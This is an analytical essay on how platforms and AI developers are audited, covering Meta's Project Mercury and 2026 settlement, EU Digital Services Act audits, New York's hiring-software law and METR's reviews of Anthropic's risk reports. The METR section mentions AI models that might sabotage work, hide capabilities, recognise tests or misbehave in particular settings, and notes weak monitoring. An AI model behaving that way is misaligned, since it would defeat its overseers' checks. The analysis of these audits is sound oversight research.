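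Meta rejects this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the work because the method was flawed. According to Fast Company, his main objection was that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". People who believe Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better after leaving it simply because they expected to. Stone argued that such a result doesn't show "anything about the actual effect of using the platform". The filing shows that some Meta employees rejected the idea that media coverage of the company had influenced the results.

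Stone's objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the effect was imaginary. Randomly assigning people to leave Facebook doesn't remove the problem, because they know they have left and their expectations could affect how they feel. If the researchers had asked participants beforehand what they expected, an auditor with the full data could check whether those who expected to feel better improved more than the rest. Even that might not settle the question, since the people who thought Facebook was bad for them may have been right.

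A better check would change something users don't notice. In an ordinary A/B test, people usually don't know which version they have, so their expectations should be about the same in both groups. For example, Meta could have lowered the weight on posts that invite social comparison and added mood questions to the surveys it already runs. An outside auditor couldn't run this test without experimental access.

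*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how big the effect might be, using the 2020 deactivation experiments described earlier. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who left for only the first week. For Instagram the difference was 0.041. The study has the same weakness as Project Mercury, because participants knew whether they were off the platform, but its results point in the same direction.

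Detecting an average effect of 0.060 standard deviations takes about 4,400 people per group, so an outside panel of 1,000 volunteers would probably miss it. The average would also be 0.060 if 6% of users improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed.

Neither study shows which part of Facebook is responsible, because leaving the platform removes the ranking, the notifications, the advertisements and contact with friends at once. To learn whether years of tuning had made the product worse, an auditor would need a holdout group instead.

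#### An argument for a trial

The details of Project Mercury became public through a 235-page brief, the *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Lawyers for six school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube filed it that November, after the companies asked the judge to decide the cases in their favour without a trial. The lawyers had to show enough disputed evidence to justify a jury trial, so they had no reason to include results that helped Meta.

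Stone made a similar complaint in a post reproduced by Firstpost, pointing to a writer's caveat that everything in the coverage relied on "plaintiffs' context". In the case of one district, Breathitt County in Kentucky, the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to rule for the companies without a trial. That decision meant a jury could hear the evidence, but not that the judge had accepted the plaintiffs' account of Project Mercury.

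Meta could answer the complaint about context by publishing the study, including its sample size, its questions and the reasons staff gave for stopping it.

### What the 2026 trials decided

PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes two jury verdicts against Meta in March 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a total of $6 million.

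New Mexico argued that Meta knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. In August, a judge there ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to address harm to young people and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that the order also requires warnings on the platforms, and that Meta disagrees with the verdict.

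A third trial opened in federal court in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey alleged that Meta had designed features that drive compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications. The states obtained these through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other.

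Discovery gives government lawyers a form of outside-the-box access that academics almost never get, but lawyers use it to prove particular claims. A jury decides whether a company was negligent or deceptive, and doesn't have to estimate how much a change in ranking reduces the average teenager's sleep. The verdicts are therefore strong evidence that the plaintiffs' case persuaded ordinary people who had also heard Meta's defence, but they aren't a substitute for a randomised test.

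Meta settled the Oakland case in the second week of a trial that was due to last about six. Had the trial continued, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would probably have testified, and more of the internal research might have entered the public record.

### What the settlement lets an auditor check

The judge approved the settlement on 26 August 2026. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay up to about $17.2 billion over ten years. About $5 billion of that depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to roughly $18 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

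By default, teenagers in the states that settled will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can loosen these limits. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours. Meta must also hide like counts, interrupt long sessions and regularly offer teenagers a chronological feed without steering their choice.

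The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that these changes leave the business of capturing young people's attention intact. The terms do mostly restrict how long teenagers can use the product, and don't change the objective used to rank the posts they see. A chronological feed removes that objective for anyone who chooses it, but only 24% of participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study of X had been using its chronological feed. Infinite scroll also remains, although the European Commission had named it in its July preliminary findings on addictive design.

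An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of state attorneys general, will check whether Meta carries out the settlement's terms. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that the auditor will have access to staff, systems, raw data and internal communications, which is far more than any outside researcher described so far has had. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but it otherwise doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

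The day after the announcement, Matthew Lawrence, a law professor at Emory University, criticised the agreement for providing "no real disclosure of harm" and, as far as he could see, no monitoring of internal data (Hendrix, 2026, *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement*). He stressed that he had been given only an hour with the document. He appears to have been wrong about the data, since the auditor can see a great deal of it. But PPC Land reports that the auditor can demand only material reasonably relevant to judging whether Meta has implemented the terms, which supports Lawrence's point about harm.

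The auditor can use Meta's logs to check whether the night-time block really closes the app at midnight and how many teenagers get round it with a second account. The logs wouldn't show whether teenagers then sleep longer, because they might open TikTok instead. Meta could refuse to provide data for a study of sleep on the grounds that it has nothing to do with implementation, though it might agree.

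The rules on interruptions come closer to measuring an effect. Meta must give the auditor data on how well the pauses work, with separate figures for teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day and those who average at least 90. This should help the auditor notice if the pauses work for light users but fail for heavy ones. However, shortening a session may not make anyone healthier.

The public will see less. The auditor must publish a summary of each final report, leaving out anything confidential, and PPC Land expected the first summary to take more than a year. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents and researchers are unlikely to see the data. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to establish independently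 whether the new measures work, now that Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to study its platforms.

Meta's announcement described an independent research foundation that would receive data from consenting users. PPC Land found no mention of the foundation in the agreement, so the auditor has no power to check whether Meta creates it.

Outsiders may be able to learn something by comparing states with different rules. Florida didn't join the settlement, and New Mexico has its own limit, equivalent to about three hours a day. If Meta applies the two-hour limit only where it has to, researchers could survey teenagers' sleep before and after the change in Florida and in a state that settled. If average sleep rose by 12 minutes in the state that settled and by 4 in Florida, the estimated effect would be the difference, 8 minutes. The researchers wouldn't need Meta's permission,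 but this would be weaker evidence than a randomised test, because something else might change in only one of the states.

### How selection distorts the public record

The public has seen a tiny fraction of these companies' internal tests, and the people who released them had reasons for their selection. Whistleblowers copy documents that alarm them, plaintiffs quote findings that help their case, and companies publish results that make them look competent or honest. OpenAI's account is unusually frank about its mistakes, but OpenAI still decided what to include.

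This selection can mislead even when every document is genuine, as with the winner's curse. Suppose a company ran 10,000 harmless tests and measured users' mood in each. By chance alone, the ten worst results would average about 3.4 standard errors below zero, well beyond the two or so that researchers usually require for statistical significance. A jury that saw only those ten would have good reason to think the company was hurting people, unless it knew that 10,000 harmless tests should produce about ten results that bad.

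A company can benefit from the same arithmetic by publishing only its ten best results. So an auditor who receives an alarming or reassuring test result should ask how many similar tests the company ran and how they turned out. Repeating the test with new users would also help, since a chance result is unlikely to recur. The Facebook documents are more convincing than a single striking result because they describe several changes to reshared posts that all reduced misinformation.

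Records also tend to become public too late to protect the people they concern. Project Mercury dates from 2020, but the public didn't learn about it until November 2025. The states sued Meta in October 2023, and their case took almost three more years to reach trial. Someone who was 13 when the study took place was about 19 when the settlement took effect. By then Meta had changed its feed many times, so the study couldn't show how the current version affected teenagers.

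The GPT-4o account came out within days, partly because anyone who used the model could see the problem. A company has much less reason to explain a harm that users can't see. Lubin and Iyer propose that regulators and approved researchers routinely get experiment records, which would reduce the delay in disclosure and the selection of what is disclosed.

Even with access to a company's records, auditors can't see harms the company never measured, such as lost sleep or debt. Lawsuits may discourage companies from measuring these harms. After Project Mercury, a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to study its users' mental health, because a study that finds harm can become evidence in court.

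## What formal audits have examined and concluded

Formal audits are meant to be more regular than leaks and lawsuits. An auditor gets a list of duties or claims to check and publishes at least part of the conclusions. The European Union runs a large audit scheme for online platforms. New York City has a much narrower one for hiring software, and the AI company Anthropic has let an outside group review its safety claims.

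### Yearly audits in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year they must assess the risks their services create, including risks to children and public health, and try to reduce them. Article 37 also requires them to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor gives an opinion on compliance with each duty, or issues a *disclaimer*, declining to give one. The reports go to the European Commission, which enforces these duties and can open a case based on what it reads.

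The Act doesn't define how much evidence is enough. Solarova and colleagues note that the Commission's rules for auditors require only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable. They accept that rigid rules might not suit some platforms, but the loose standard leaves each audit firm to decide how thoroughly to investigate.

In the first round, the auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking matters other than past financial accounts. Under this standard, auditors can use five techniques. The examples in the table are invented and concern a button that lets users see less of a topic.

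| Technique | What the auditor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents, settings or samples of code | Reads the button's specification |
| Observation | Watches someone carry out a procedure | Watches an engineer press the button |
| Inquiry | Questions people who know the system | Asks the product manager what the button does |
| Confirmation | Gets corroboration from a third party | Asks a contractor who tested the button |
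| Re-performance | Carries out the procedure independently | Presses the button on a new account and looks at the next posts |

These techniques come from financial auditing, where they work well because the procedures being audited rarely change. Suppose a firm requires two managers to sign every payment above €10,000. If a tenth of these payments lacked a signature, an auditor who drew 25 at random would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. A rule that works today will probably also work next month.

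A platform might similarly require a child-safety review of every change to its ranking. Suppose it makes 1,000 changes in a year, and ten of them harm children. An auditor who samples 25 changes has only about a 22% chance of picking at least one of the ten. The auditor would normally check that a reviewer had signed the form, which the reviewer may well have done for all 1,000. To learn how a change affected children, the auditor would need the results of its A/B test, and those would help only if the test had measured something relevant.

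### What the 2024 auditors checked

Solarova and colleagues read the public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024 and totalled about 180 pages. The accounting firm EY audited the first three services, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. The researchers compared how the auditors handled the same few rules on each service.

One rule requires platforms to let users choose between ranking options and change their choice at any time. EY reported that it compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the options, and that the options influenced the results. For Facebook and Instagram, it reported that the controls existed and were easy to reach. The Facebook and Instagram reports are nearly identical, although the services differ.

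Neither check measured how large an effect the controls have. Kaplan and colleagues found that TikTok's "Not Interested" button removed most cooking videos from a feed. An auditor who asked only whether the button had any effect could have given the same answer if it had removed one cooking video in 20.

Among these reports, KPMG's on TikTok comes closest to a direct admission that the method doesn't suit the system. KPMG couldn't tell whether the options had altered the recommendations properly throughout the period, because it "could not obtain sufficient evidence" on every change to TikTok's recommender systems. Any auditor will have this problem with a platform that runs hundreds of tests at once, unless the platform keeps a complete record of what changed and when.

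Another rule bans advertising based on *profiling*, the automated analysis of personal data, when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube sorts minors from adults, but its report gave no accuracy figure or method. For Meta, EY took reasonable certainty to mean the age the user had stated. That definition has some basis in the Act, which also says that platforms needn't collect extra personal data to work out who is a minor. But if a 15-year-old signs up as a 19-year-old, Meta can show her profiled advertisements and an auditor using that definition will record no fault.

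The auditors also checked a ban on targeting advertisements through profiling that uses sensitive data, such as a person's health or politics.

- On YouTube, EY found that advertisers couldn't select sensitive categories.
- For Meta, it noted that the contract made whoever controlled the data responsible for what a campaign used.
- KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords.

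An advertiser could satisfy all three checks and still reach people with diabetes by choosing an audience interested in sugar-free recipes and glucose meters. Solarova and colleagues make the general point that such checks test whether a company applies a rule, not whether its system achieves the forbidden result by another route. The paired advertisements that Imana and colleagues used to detect discrimination would come closer to revealing that result, because they measure who actually sees an advertisement.

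KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence, while EY gave YouTube and Meta positive ones on evidence that looks no stronger. Solarova and colleagues suspect that the system rewards auditors for not mentioning the limits of their work. The pattern is worrying, but it comes from four reports by two firms, so it could mean that KPMG was stricter than EY. The researchers also worked from the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests.

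None of these rules required auditors to ask whether the feed left people worse off. The duty to assess and reduce risks comes closer to that question, but it is also the duty for which the law gives auditors the least to measure against.

### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

The Digital Services Act audits are now in their third year. For *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) searched the documents published by 1 December. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, which gives auditors a firmer standard than they had in the first round. But Scott and Jahangir warn that the documents don't address whether companies are keeping their users safe.

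The harshest opinion they describe concerns Pornhub. The site again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, as it had in 2025. This shows that an auditor can repeatedly give a poor rating to the company that pays it. But this failing was easy to see, because anyone who opens the site can find out whether it checks ages, without examining A/B tests or ranking weights. Pornhub kept its policy after the first bad opinion. The Act lets a company reject its auditor's recommendations if it explains why and describes what it is doing instead.

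Other figures in the 2026 documents are harder to interpret. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir couldn't tell whether that was all the synthetic video on the platform. TikTok would have labelled about 76% of such videos if users had posted 100 million, but only about 8% if they had posted a billion. An auditor can confirm the 75.7 million from TikTok's logs, but would have to examine a random sample of unlabelled videos to estimate how many TikTok missed.

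The risks a company chooses to describe also shape what its auditor looks at. X is under investigation over sexual images that its Grok chatbot allegedly made of people without their consent. In its 2026 risk assessment, X accepts that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but it mostly treats them as something people make elsewhere and then post on X.

### What the Commission found on the same services

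The Commission investigates some of the companies that these auditors examine. Where both have looked at the same duty, comparing their findings gives some idea of what audits miss. But the Commission can be wrong, and most of its findings so far are preliminary, so the company can still contest them before a decision.

| Service and subject | Auditor | Commission | How far the two are comparable |
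|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub, protection of minors | FTI Consulting: non-compliant in 2025 and 2026 | Preliminary finding of a breach, 2026 | Same subject and overlapping period |
| Facebook and Instagram, children | EY, 2024: positive on profiled advertising to minors | Preliminary finding that Meta fails to keep out under-13s, 2026 | Different duty, later date |
| TikTok, protection of minors | KPMG, 2024: no opinion on the general duty | Preliminary findings on design, 2026 | No audit opinion to compare |

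The two agree on Pornhub. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission reached the same preliminary view of Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos. The Commission objected to their risk assessments and to age checks that only ask visitors whether they are adults.

The Meta cases differ in law but involve the same weakness. Facebook and Instagram don't accept anyone who says they are under 13, so an auditor who relied on stated ages would find no children under 13 there. The Commission considered outside evidence on how many such children use the services, and called Meta's own assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because the company hadn't taken proper account of that evidence. EY hadn't been asked how many under-13s were on Instagram, so its positive opinion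 didn't address the Commission's question. But a parent who read that Meta had passed an audit on minors might reasonably have thought that somebody had checked for under-13s.

KPMG's audit of TikTok had a different kind of gap. KPMG gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors because the Commission was already investigating it. It's understandable that a firm wouldn't want to prejudge a legal case, but the audit left out the subject that most worried the regulator, and the public had to wait for the investigation.

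Those proceedings began in February 2024 and led to preliminary findings in February 2026. Similar findings against Meta followed in July. According to Sarah K, the findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, features that companies tune to keep people using a product. In announcing the TikTok findings, the Commission said the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok could get both numbers from its own logs, and an auditor with access to those logs could have queried them in an afternoon, including separately for each arm of an A/B test.

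The comparison by Solarova and colleagues does not show that the 2024 auditors approved these designs, because it left out the duty to assess and reduce risks, which is the main duty covering addictive design. A service can satisfy an auditor on its ranking controls and advertising while the Commission builds a case that the same service is designed to be addictive. The Commission also had two years to examine TikTok, whereas an auditor has to report every year.

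The European Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million. It found that Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping and hadn't examined its own service, including whether its recommender system promoted illegal products. An auditor could have found this gap without any technical skill by asking which figures in the assessment came from Temu's own service.

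### New York City's narrow test

New York City chose a much smaller question. Under its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses automated software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

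If the software passes 40% of men and 32% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Two auditors with the same data should get the same ratio, but they could disagree about what counts as "appropriate" protection for minors. By the sample-size formula, reliably telling 32% from 40% takes about 580 applicants of each sex, which a large employer may receive in a week.

The result is clear, but the auditor learns little else. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require tests for age or disability. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to a perfect 1.0 despite being useless. The ratio also doesn't show why the rates differ.

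Compliance is also hard to check from outside. For *Null Compliance* (2024), a team led by Lucas Wright at Cornell had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports. The law covers only software that plays a substantial part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted no report broke the law or wasn't covered by it.

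The state comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement of this law in a December 2025 report. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints, which work poorly for this law because rejected applicants rarely know that software made the decision. The law's precise metric didn't lead to much auditing, because someone also had to find out which companies were using the software.

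### An AI developer's safety claims

Auditing whether an AI developer's models might cause a catastrophe is much more open-ended than calculating a fixed ratio. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's answers to that question several times in 2026, each time with different access.

In March, METR received an unredacted version of a report on the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that the report mostly represented its evidence clearly. METR had far less information in June, when it did a quick evaluation of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). It gave the model 38 difficult software tasks through the ordinary programming interface and got a little extra information from Anthropic. The tasks were too few and too easy to put an upper limit on what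 the model could do. METR thought the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

Anthropic's next full assessment, its August *Risk Report* (2026), argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also argues that severe *misalignment* throughout a model's behaviour, in which the model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report rated the resulting risk of catastrophe "low". The previous rating had been "very low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The same article notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse in chemistry and biology, which suggests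 that even insiders with full access can overlook a broken safeguard for that long.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the claims about misalignment for METR in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without testing the models or examining the underlying data, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

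Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They believed this mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The distinction matters because models keep getting more capable, and one that is safe only because it can't do much harm will need better safeguards once it can. Among the limitations of its methods, Anthropic lists several ways they could miss a problem. Its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, or might recognise tests more often than it thinks. Some misalignment might appear only in particular settings and be harder to find than Anthropic expects. Anthropic had seen a mild version of this in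 its experiment with planted saboteurs, which misbehaved mostly on tasks resembling its internal work.

Examples that appear only in the internal version of the report led the reviewers to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor who had only the published report would therefore have been more reassured, despite seeing less evidence.

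#### Eleven weeks inside

METR had much wider access for another study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI.

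In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this less confidently, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was true, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the figure was to 2.

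METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Interviews and polls alone would have been a poor guide to this rate. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff speed also differs from the pace of model improvement, since a faster worker may still wait days for a training run. The weakness of inquiry, one of the five techniques in ISAE 3000, is that people can answer honestly without knowing what the auditor needs to know.

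The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to say where evidence was missing and whether a conclusion depended on it, so readers at least know which findings they are taking on trust.

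METR again agreed in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk was low as of July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews of the August report covered different sections, so they don't show directly what wider access adds. Still, METR could use the private indicators to question where Anthropic had placed itself relative to that threshold, which a reader of the public report couldn't do.

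Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that "auditing" is the right word yet. An accountant checks a company's figures against agreed rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Training may also have taught models to do well on the tests that companies report. If she is right, sharing the evidence widely matters more than having one trusted group approve it, because researchers need the evidence to develop the methods.

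### Who pays the auditor, and who can stop the work

A platform in the EU chooses and pays its own auditor. Solarova and colleagues discuss *audit capture*, in which auditors come to depend on the companies they audit and judge them leniently. As safeguards, the Act bars auditors that sold the platform other services connected with the audited matters in the previous year, limits an auditor to ten years in a row with the same platform, and bans fees that depend on the result. These rules don't stop a platform from replacing a strict firm with a more lenient one after a year. Solarova and colleagues mention stronger options that have had little attention, including compulsory rotation of firms, auditors paid by the state, and adversarial auditing.

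Opinions like those of FTI Consulting and KPMG are evidence that a paying client does not always get approval. They are weaker evidence about subtler effects of payment, such as which tests a firm decides not to propose. Someone could measure those effects by having two firms audit the same service for the same period, one chosen by the platform and one by the Commission, and comparing what they tested.

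METR avoided the problem of fees by taking no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic. It received only free use of the company's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. One member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that METR would get access like an employee's, says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

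*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's published criticism suggests that its ties to AI companies haven't silenced it, but outsiders can't tell what it might have written without them.

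The objection about authority is harder to answer. Partway through the eleven weeks, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR hadn't reached a conclusion on the subject by then, so nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the result would have embarrassed the company. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. A platform under the DSA has less room to restrict an audit, because the Act requires it to give its auditors all relevant data, admit them to its premises and answer their questions.

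## What access would let an auditor see the harm

Auditors entitled to all relevant data, as under the DSA, still have to work out which data are relevant. Researchers disagree about how much auditors need beyond black-box access.

### Is black-box access enough?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that querying a system can prove that it has a fault but not that it has none, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Their example is a chatbot that might tell conservatives and liberals what each group wants to hear. An auditor could test it with many conversations and still miss the ones in which it panders. If the model's internal activity contained no trace of the user's politics, the auditor would have stronger evidence that it treats both groups alike. Casper and colleagues also want outside-the-box access,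 such as information about the training data, partly because it helps auditors decide where to look. For example, an auditor who learns that the people who produced the data were unrepresentative has a better idea of which biases to test for.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms at her own company, replied in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that an auditor's job is to decide whether a system is harming people, and that engineers can find out which component is at fault. She argued that an auditor who also earned money by fixing problems would have a conflict of interest. She also denied that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people.

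This disagreement is partly about words. O'Neil gets her data from companies, or from regulators who make companies hand it over, so she has outside-the-box access as well as black-box access.

O'Neil's method suits lending and hiring, where the records include the decision that may have wronged someone. A feed's records contain posts and clicks but not how well users slept, and they usually lack a comparison group. A reader of her blog raised the related concern that people's own preferences could confound the historical data.

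In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have. They argue that an auditor can attribute what a query reveals to the system, and can repeat the test after the company changes its model. But the result applies only to the version that answered the query, as the Volkswagen case showed. Cen and Alur also accept that outputs don't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

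One proposal for deciding how much more access an auditor needs is to treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The audit starts from a presumption, and whoever wants to overturn it has to produce the evidence. Once the presumption and the acceptable risk of error are fixed, statisticians can calculate how much evidence the test requires.

The legal presumption matters a lot when harm is rare. If the law presumes that a feed change is harmless, a company that tests it on 1,000 teenagers will probably pass, because such a small test would rarely detect the harm. If the law presumes harm until the company shows that any loss of sleep is below a set limit, the company will probably fail with the same test, which gives it a reason to run a bigger one.

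### Matching the access to the question

The tests with planted objectives showed that training data could help auditors more than access to the model's internals. The most useful kind of access depends on what the auditor wants to know.

| Question | Access that can answer it | What it still can't show |
|---|---|---|
| What is the company optimising? | Goals, the scoring formula with its live weights, and teams' targets | Whether the optimisation harms anyone |
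| What did one change do? | The experiment record | Harms the company didn't measure, or that appeared after the test |
| Who was hurt? | Results for groups that the auditor chooses | Harm linked to traits that nobody recorded |
| What did many changes do together? | A dated log of launches and a holdout group | Exactly how much each launch contributed |
| Did the audit see the real system? | Covert accounts, or records the auditor collects independently | How users fared, or what the company will change next |

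An auditor can learn more from a team's targets than from the ranking formula. A team that has to increase evening use might change the ranking, send more notifications or make videos play automatically. An auditor who read only the formula would miss the notifications and the autoplay.

To find out who was hurt, auditors have to be able to choose how users are grouped. A company's standard breakdown by age, sex and country wouldn't separate teenagers who sleep badly from other teenagers.

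Auditors can check a company's records against a fairly small independent sample, just as they can check its answers against ones they already know. If a company has falsified 5% of the feed histories it provides, an auditor who secretly holds donated copies of 60 of those histories has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that doesn't match.

Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose what access they had. A finding of no harm is much weaker evidence from an auditor who saw only the app than from one who could query the results of every test.

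### One harmful change, seen with each kind of access

Suppose an app has 20 million teenage users, and a new ranking raises their average daily use by 2%. Most of them are not harmed. But 1% of them, or 200,000, already sleep badly and often open the app at night, and the new ranking makes each of them sleep 30 minutes less a night.

If teenagers' sleep has a standard deviation of one hour, the affected teenagers lose half a standard deviation. Averaged over all 20 million, the loss is 18 seconds a night.

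**Black-box access.** An auditor could use simulated accounts to open the app at 1 a.m. and might find that the feed now offers longer videos. This is a useful clue, but simulated accounts can't show whether real users lose sleep. If 1,000 teenagers donated their histories, about ten would belong to the harmed group, assuming that harmed teenagers volunteered as readily as the others. Their histories might show more use after midnight, but not its cause.

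With **white-box access**, an auditor could inspect the code and model parameters, and might find that engineers had doubled the weight on predicted viewing time. The auditor could then run the old and new rankings on the same posts to see which ones moved up. This would help explain why use rose, but it wouldn't show how well users slept.

An internal planning document might show that the team's target was longer evening sessions. The auditor would have a good reason to look at night-time use, but still no measurement of harm.

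Suppose the company gave the new ranking to a million teenagers and kept another million on the old one. Use rose by 2% and satisfaction stayed the same, so the team launched the change. An auditor with access to the experiment record would know that the change caused the rise in use. But the record wouldn't show the harm to their sleep, because the company didn't measure it.

**New queries on the test's data.** The logs behind that record contain much more than its summary. Suppose 5% of teenagers on the old ranking typically use the app for at least half an hour between midnight and 5 a.m. If all the teenagers harmed by the new ranking start doing so too, the share rises to 6%. By the sample-size formula, detecting this increase takes about 8,300 teenagers per group, and the test had a million. The auditor could detect it with a single query, without surveying anyone. The company could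 still argue that late-night use isn't the same as lost sleep.

A required question about sleep problems, asked before the test, could let an auditor detect the harm. If 5% of teenagers answer a survey, the test yields 50,000 answers per group, but detecting the average loss of 18 seconds of sleep would take 640,000. If 5% of teenagers had reported sleep problems before the test, including everyone the change later harmed, the test would yield 2,500 answers per group from these teenagers. Among those given the new ranking, one in five lost half an hour of sleep, so the average loss is six minutes, which takes only 1,600 answers per group to detect. This assumes that tired teenagers answer surveys as often as others.

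**A holdout group and launch log.** If the company keeps 0.5% of its teenage users on an older version, the holdout group contains 100,000 people. That is easily enough to detect the rise in late-night use, which requires about 4,200 people, but too few to detect the average loss of sleep, which requires 320,000. Both requirements are about half the usual number because the other group is very large. The comparison would also capture any interaction with other launches, such as video autoplay. The auditor could then use the launch log to see what changed when late-night use began to rise, and read the experiment records for those changes.

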